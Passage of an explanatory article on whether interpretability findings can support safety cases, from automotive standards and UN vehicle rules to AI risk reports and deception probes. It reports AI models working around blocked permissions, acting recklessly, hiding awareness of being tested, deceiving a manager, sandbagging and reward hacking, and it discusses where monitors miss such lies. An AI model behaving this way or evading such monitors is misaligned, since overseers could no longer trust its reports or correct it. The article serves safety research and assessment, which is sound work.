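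According to the report, engineers could in the long run assure learned algorithms much as they assure other safety-related systems today, if AI became explainable enough. For now, it considers such explainability impractical as a general requirement for Class II technology, its term for AI that needs additional methods because existing safety standards aren't enough. Heat maps of a network's internal nodes may still help with verification and audits, especially when a system doesn't behave as its developers intended.

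Another suggestion in the report is for a person to study the network, extract some knowledge from it and write that knowledge as traditional software. If this software replaces the network in the car, engineers can trace and test it by ordinary means, so it doesn't matter much whether the explanation of the network was correct. This could work for a simple control rule but is unlikely to work for recognising pedestrians in a picture.

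The report also describes a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road. The driver takes over from the automated system because its cautious driving makes no sense to them. An explanation on the dashboard could prevent this, and the manufacturer could test whether it does by measuring how often drivers take over when they shouldn't.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include them.

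### A catalogue of methods

ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), covers explainability in all industries. It lists methods that developers, auditors, regulators and others can choose to suit their purposes, such as finding the cause of a wrong decision or checking that a decision was made for the right reasons. The methods range from switching off parts of a system to building models that people can read directly. The list is explicitly incomplete, and following the specification is voluntary.

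The specification includes at least one method that resembles concept analysis. Its list of abbreviations contains CEM-MAF, which explains a classification through high-level attributes, such as hair colour in a picture of a face.

For a safety case, the definitions may matter more than the catalogue. An explanation can express a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which gives information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not the system used it. If the pedestrian detector marks someone on a pavement, "there is a human outline here" is a good justification even if the network reacted only to the pavement. An assessor needs to know which kind the company is offering, because only a rationale supports a use claim.

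The specification also allows explanations for end users to put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to how the system works. That may be reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but it would be dangerous in a safety argument. An ISO/IEC draft had an annex on such problems, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

### Voluntary standards and their status

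UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument that addresses a long list of topics, and to have it independently assessed. The standard sets no pass mark for the product's performance. An explanation could be part of the evidence, and the assessor would have to judge how much it supports the claim.

| Document | Type | Possible place for explanations |
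|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Finding the causes of malfunctions, though written for conventional electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Finding conditions that trigger errors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | A safety-related property, a development measure or evidence |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Evidence in a safety case |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Help with verification, audits and accident investigation |
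| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary specification | A catalogue of methods for different purposes |

None of these documents is binding by itself, though a contract or a law can make one so.

### Explanations as part of the product

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project with demonstrations for cars, trains and spacecraft, tries to include explanations in safety engineering from the start. ADR Association's webinar announcement *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls this "explainability by design". It identifies a lack of systematic ways to integrate explanations into AI systems and their development, especially where safety is essential.

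An explanation can be easier to assess when it is built into the product and has a specific function. TR 5469 describes designs in which a monitor checks a network's inputs, outputs or internal activations and switches to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. As with Schwalbe's rule checks, engineers can measure how well such a monitor works without proving that it describes the network correctly. If the monitor also uses AI, they have to consider how independent it is of the network it monitors.

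The NVIDIA experiment shows why these measurements are necessary. The driving model also produces short written reasons for its actions. In the quarter of disturbed cases where its planned path deviated most, the reasons changed only 48.4% of the time. A monitor that relied on changes in the reasons would have missed just over half of these large deviations.

### The safety case in UN vehicle rules

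Vehicle approval rules, unlike the standards, have legal force. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a UN Global Technical Regulation, which can also serve countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Global Technical Regulation needs national law to take effect.

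Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle regulation forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes the safety case as an alternative to a single performance threshold.

Under the proposed Global Technical Regulation, the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that they need audited safety processes, structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and a data recorder in the vehicle.

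A manufacturer could include a concept analysis in such a case. Where an authority approves vehicles before sale, its reviewers would decide how much credit the analysis deserves. The new rules have not taken effect, so there are no approvals under them yet to show how authorities will treat such evidence.

Simulation offers a useful precedent. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A simulated road can support a safety claim only if it resembles real roads in the ways that matter for that claim, so the manufacturer has to provide evidence about the tool as well as its results. Authorities could extend this requirement to explanation methods with little change, as they could EASA's objectives for surrogate models.

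Monitoring after sale can also test claims made before approval. If the company argues that the background doesn't affect detection, it should record the background whenever the car brakes late for a person. A cluster of late braking on roads without pavements would be evidence against the claim, and the company would have to revise its safety case.

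## Interpretability findings in risk reports on large language models

No authority certifies large language models. The developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, then publishes its reasons. A system card, published with a new model, reports tests of its abilities and behaviour. A risk report uses such results to support a conclusion about danger, so it is the closest equivalent to a safety case for these models. For example, the argument about sabotage in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) consists of numbered claims with evidence under each.

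Outsiders can examine these documents but can't withhold approval, whereas an aviation authority can refuse a certificate if it finds the supporting evidence inadequate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first such report as a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company published an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR later examined the February report's section on AI that automates research and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

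### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) is the clearest example of a risk argument that cites evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding and data generation, often with little supervision. Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm later, for instance by tampering with safety research. It considered separately whether the model would try and whether it would succeed, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

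The internal measurements are in Anthropic's system card for the same model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers then used gradients to estimate which features mattered for the model's output. A common way to do this is

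attribution of feature i ≈ zᵢ · ∂y/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is how active the feature is and y is the output of interest. The product approximates how much y would fall if somebody switched the feature off. Unlike a TCAV score, it takes account of size, but it is still an estimate based on tiny changes.

*Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. This is best read as a presence claim with some support for use. The feature labels need the same caution as the "landing gear" label did in the aircraft photographs. When a model works around a blocked permission, its context contains a lot of text about permissions and security, so a "security bypass" feature might respond to that subject rather than to any intention. Comparing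 these episodes with ones where the model did similar work with permission would help distinguish these two explanations.

The summary also says the autoencoder was trained on a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. If training continued after the snapshot, Anthropic would need to show that the findings still hold for the released model, as EASA would expect for a network installed on an aircraft.

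Internal evidence has a different and much smaller role in the risk update. Anthropic argues that earlier Claude models were very unlikely to have been hiding dangerous goals, mainly because they weren't capable enough to hide them for months without a slip. It adds that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models. The conclusion about earlier models supports the expectation that Mythos Preview has no such goals either. Anthropic also acknowledges weaknesses in the other evidence about whether Mythos Preview would try to cause harm.

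| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | Weakness it acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on training tasks | Found and fixed many tasks that could reward cheating | Missed some, and nobody had measured how well the checks work |
| Monitoring during training | No sign of unexpected, coherent goals | Some misaligned behaviour might leave no visible trace in training |
| Experience with earlier models | No warning signs of hidden goals after release | The jump in ability was larger than usual, so this counts for less |
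| Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle misalignment | The experiments used much less capable models |
| Interpretability on recent models | Further reassurance | "Limited" |

Anthropic also relied on behavioural tests, trial use by its own staff, tests of the model's ability to act covertly, and security measures meant to stop an attempt from succeeding. The conclusion would still hold without the interpretability evidence, although that evidence matters somewhat more than the one sentence about it suggests, because the alignment assessment also used it.

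Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, also lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several reasons for believing that the model could not undermine its own assessment.

### When the rating changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August 2026 presents the argument more formally, making eight claims about misalignment. The third is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting the model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", which is an absence claim expressed as a probability. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability evidence.

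Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, doubts that there is a firm rule for turning any of this evidence into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November card, he calls such judgements "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. His complaint would apply more strongly to internal evidence, because a test score can at least go up or down between models, while nobody has said what an autoencoder would have to find for the rating to change.

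Some of the internal findings also involve a lot of interpretation. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that these actions are transgressive. A measurement can show that a feature associated with transgression is active, but whether this amounts to awareness depends on what else the feature responds to and how the model uses it.

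A newer tool makes this step harder to see, because its output is ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description:

h → description → ĥ, trained to make ĥ close to h

During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but, as the researchers point out, does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, where the right answer was known, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it. This is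 the right type of evidence for using the tool to choose what to investigate. Before relying on an audit that found no problem, a certifier would also want to know how often agents with the tool miss one.

### A probe for deception

The most direct internal evidence for a claim like "this model is not deceiving its users" would come from a probe that detects deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

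A linear probe was trained on each of two datasets. One paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other contained answers from short role-playing scenarios in which the model was either honest or deceptive.

The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on an illegal tip and then hides the reason from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

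The probe transferred impressively from such simple examples, but the researchers judged its performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception. One reason for caution is that the 1% false alarm rate applies to ordinary chat, and honest conversations about fraud, fiction or computer security might set off the probe more often. A probe trained on instructions to be dishonest may also have learned something narrower than deception, such as the effect of being told to play a dishonest character.

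Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) later built a much broader test, *Liars' Bench*, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether they are about the world or the model itself. They tested three detection techniques, some of which read activations and some only text. All three systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone, where looking inside the model would be most valuable.

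*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tests how much a deception probe helps a monitor that can already read the conversation. Giving the monitor the probe's scores improved its results, though the researchers describe the gain as weak but encouraging. A probe with a high AUC can still add little, since a careful reader might have caught most of the same lies.

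To measure a miss rate, researchers also need responses that they know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field doesn't have enough of them. A false statement may be a mistake or part of a role the model was asked to play, so researchers can't label it strategic deception without knowing what the model believed and was trying to achieve. The aircraft company can create known test cases more easily, by repainting a sky.

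### Good enough for a monitor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles a million responses a day and that 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that detects 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,100 responses, of which 95 are deceptive. Although fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, a slower and more expensive check now has to examine only about 1% of the traffic to find 95% of the deceptive responses. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, so using one as a first filter can be well worthwhile.

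Like Schwalbe's rule checks, the monitor needs reliable error rates but doesn't require a theory of what the probe measures. A false alarm takes a little time to review, and other safeguards may catch what the probe misses.

Now suppose the company uses the same probe as evidence that a response is honest. Before checking, it thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the response is deceptive. If the probe stays silent, that falls to

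(0.05 × 0.001) / (0.05 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 1 in 20,000

This is a useful reduction, but it depends almost entirely on the miss rate of 5%. If the probe catches just 40% of deceptive responses in a new setting, the chance falls only to about one in 1,650. The company couldn't tell from the lack of a flag whether the probe was missing 5% of deceptive responses or 60%.

A safety argument would also need to cover the model as a whole, and many responses without a detection give only limited support for that, for the same reason as the flight tests that never included dusk. A probe that misses one type of deception will probably miss it each time, so a million responses without a detection are weaker evidence than a million independent trials, which would be overwhelming.

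Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that a model computes with numbers, and that features defined in human language may fail to represent what it is doing. He concludes that security mechanisms based on probing for such features "can never be completely sound", and that developers also need isolation whose guarantees don't depend on interpreting the model. Hardly any safety measure is completely sound, but the argument is right as an objection to an absence claim based on probes alone.

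Companies are already building monitors of this kind. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where an AI agent earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and says its probes can detect the cheating in real time. Reward hacking is a better target than deception in one respect, because a developer can often tell from the agent's actions whether it cheated.

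Even the evidence on monitors is recent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in December that many monitoring techniques are new and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That other evidence would include activations.

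### What Anthropic's interpretability team says about its own tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, explains a change of direction by the team whose methods appear in Anthropic's reports. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

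Part of the reason is that developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative as newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team also investigates incidents to find out what led a model to do something it shouldn't have. This resembles the accident investigations under EASA's EXP-09, where the case for using concept findings is stronger.

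Lindsey reports that the team's tools now inform monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment carries some weight because the team has good reason to think well of its own tools. It also fits the published risk arguments, which use interpretability to supplement other evidence. If a safety case relied mainly on such tools, an assessor would have good grounds to ask what evidence the developer has that Anthropic's team lacks.

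A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable progress. Both leading teams still work on interpretability, but they no longer treat a complete account of a network's mechanisms as their main goal. Such an account would best support an absence claim.

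### Interpretability in proposed safety cases

Several researchers have sketched what a full safety case for a language model might look like. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: the safeguards around the model would prevent one.
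- Trustworthiness: the model would behave well even though it could cause harm.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

The type of argument largely determines how good an interpretability finding has to be. In a control argument, a probe can be one of the safeguards, and the developer needs to know its detection and false alarm rates. A trustworthiness argument needs something close to "this model has no dangerous goals", so a probe would have to support the claim that such goals are absent. A probe that is acceptable in a control argument could therefore be nearly worthless in a trustworthiness argument.

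Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) outlines arguments for future models that might be capable of sabotage. One relies on interpretability, another on control, and the third on an analysis of what the training rewarded. They are sketches of what might work, not arguments the company claimed it could complete. To finish one based on a deception probe, a developer would have to defend at least these steps:

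1. The probe catches a stated share of deception in models that researchers have trained to deceive.
2. Those models deceive in much the same way as a real product would.
3. The probe runs on all the uses that matter.
4. When it raises an alarm, somebody responds in time.

Ordinary testing and engineering can establish the first, third and fourth steps. The second is harder because it is a version of the requirement that a trial with planted flaws should resemble the product, but here nobody has a confirmed natural example to compare with.

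*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on tests of behaviour. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it. Evidence that the model is reasonably well aligned could support these arguments. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary assumptions have not been confidently met and depend on open research problems.

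Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, writes more bluntly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he doesn't expect either interpretability or methods that only look at behaviour to provide highly reliable safeguards. He would use both, since they may fail in different cases. This is reasonable, but a safety case would have to show that they do fail in different cases. If a probe and a text monitor both miss the same subtle lies, as the *Liars' Bench* results suggest may happen, using both adds little protection.

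### The EU's code of practice

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case for these models. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

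Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a provider gives the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider doesn't have to wait for approval, so the report is not an application for a certificate, but the AI Office can ask questions about the justification.

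The code does not require interpretability. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider could add results from probes or sparse autoencoders.

Any evaluation the provider uses should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a deception probe, internal validity would require showing that the score reflects deception and not, for example, the topic of the conversation. Published probes are weakest on external validity, which would require showing that error rates measured on staged lies also hold in real use. Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to achieve, since another team can rerun a linear probe on the same activations if the developer grants access to them.

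The code also asks for independent external evaluation, with some exceptions. An outside evaluator who can only query a model can check claims about its behaviour but not about its features. A provider that wants evidence from a model's internals to count would therefore have to give an outside evaluator access to them.
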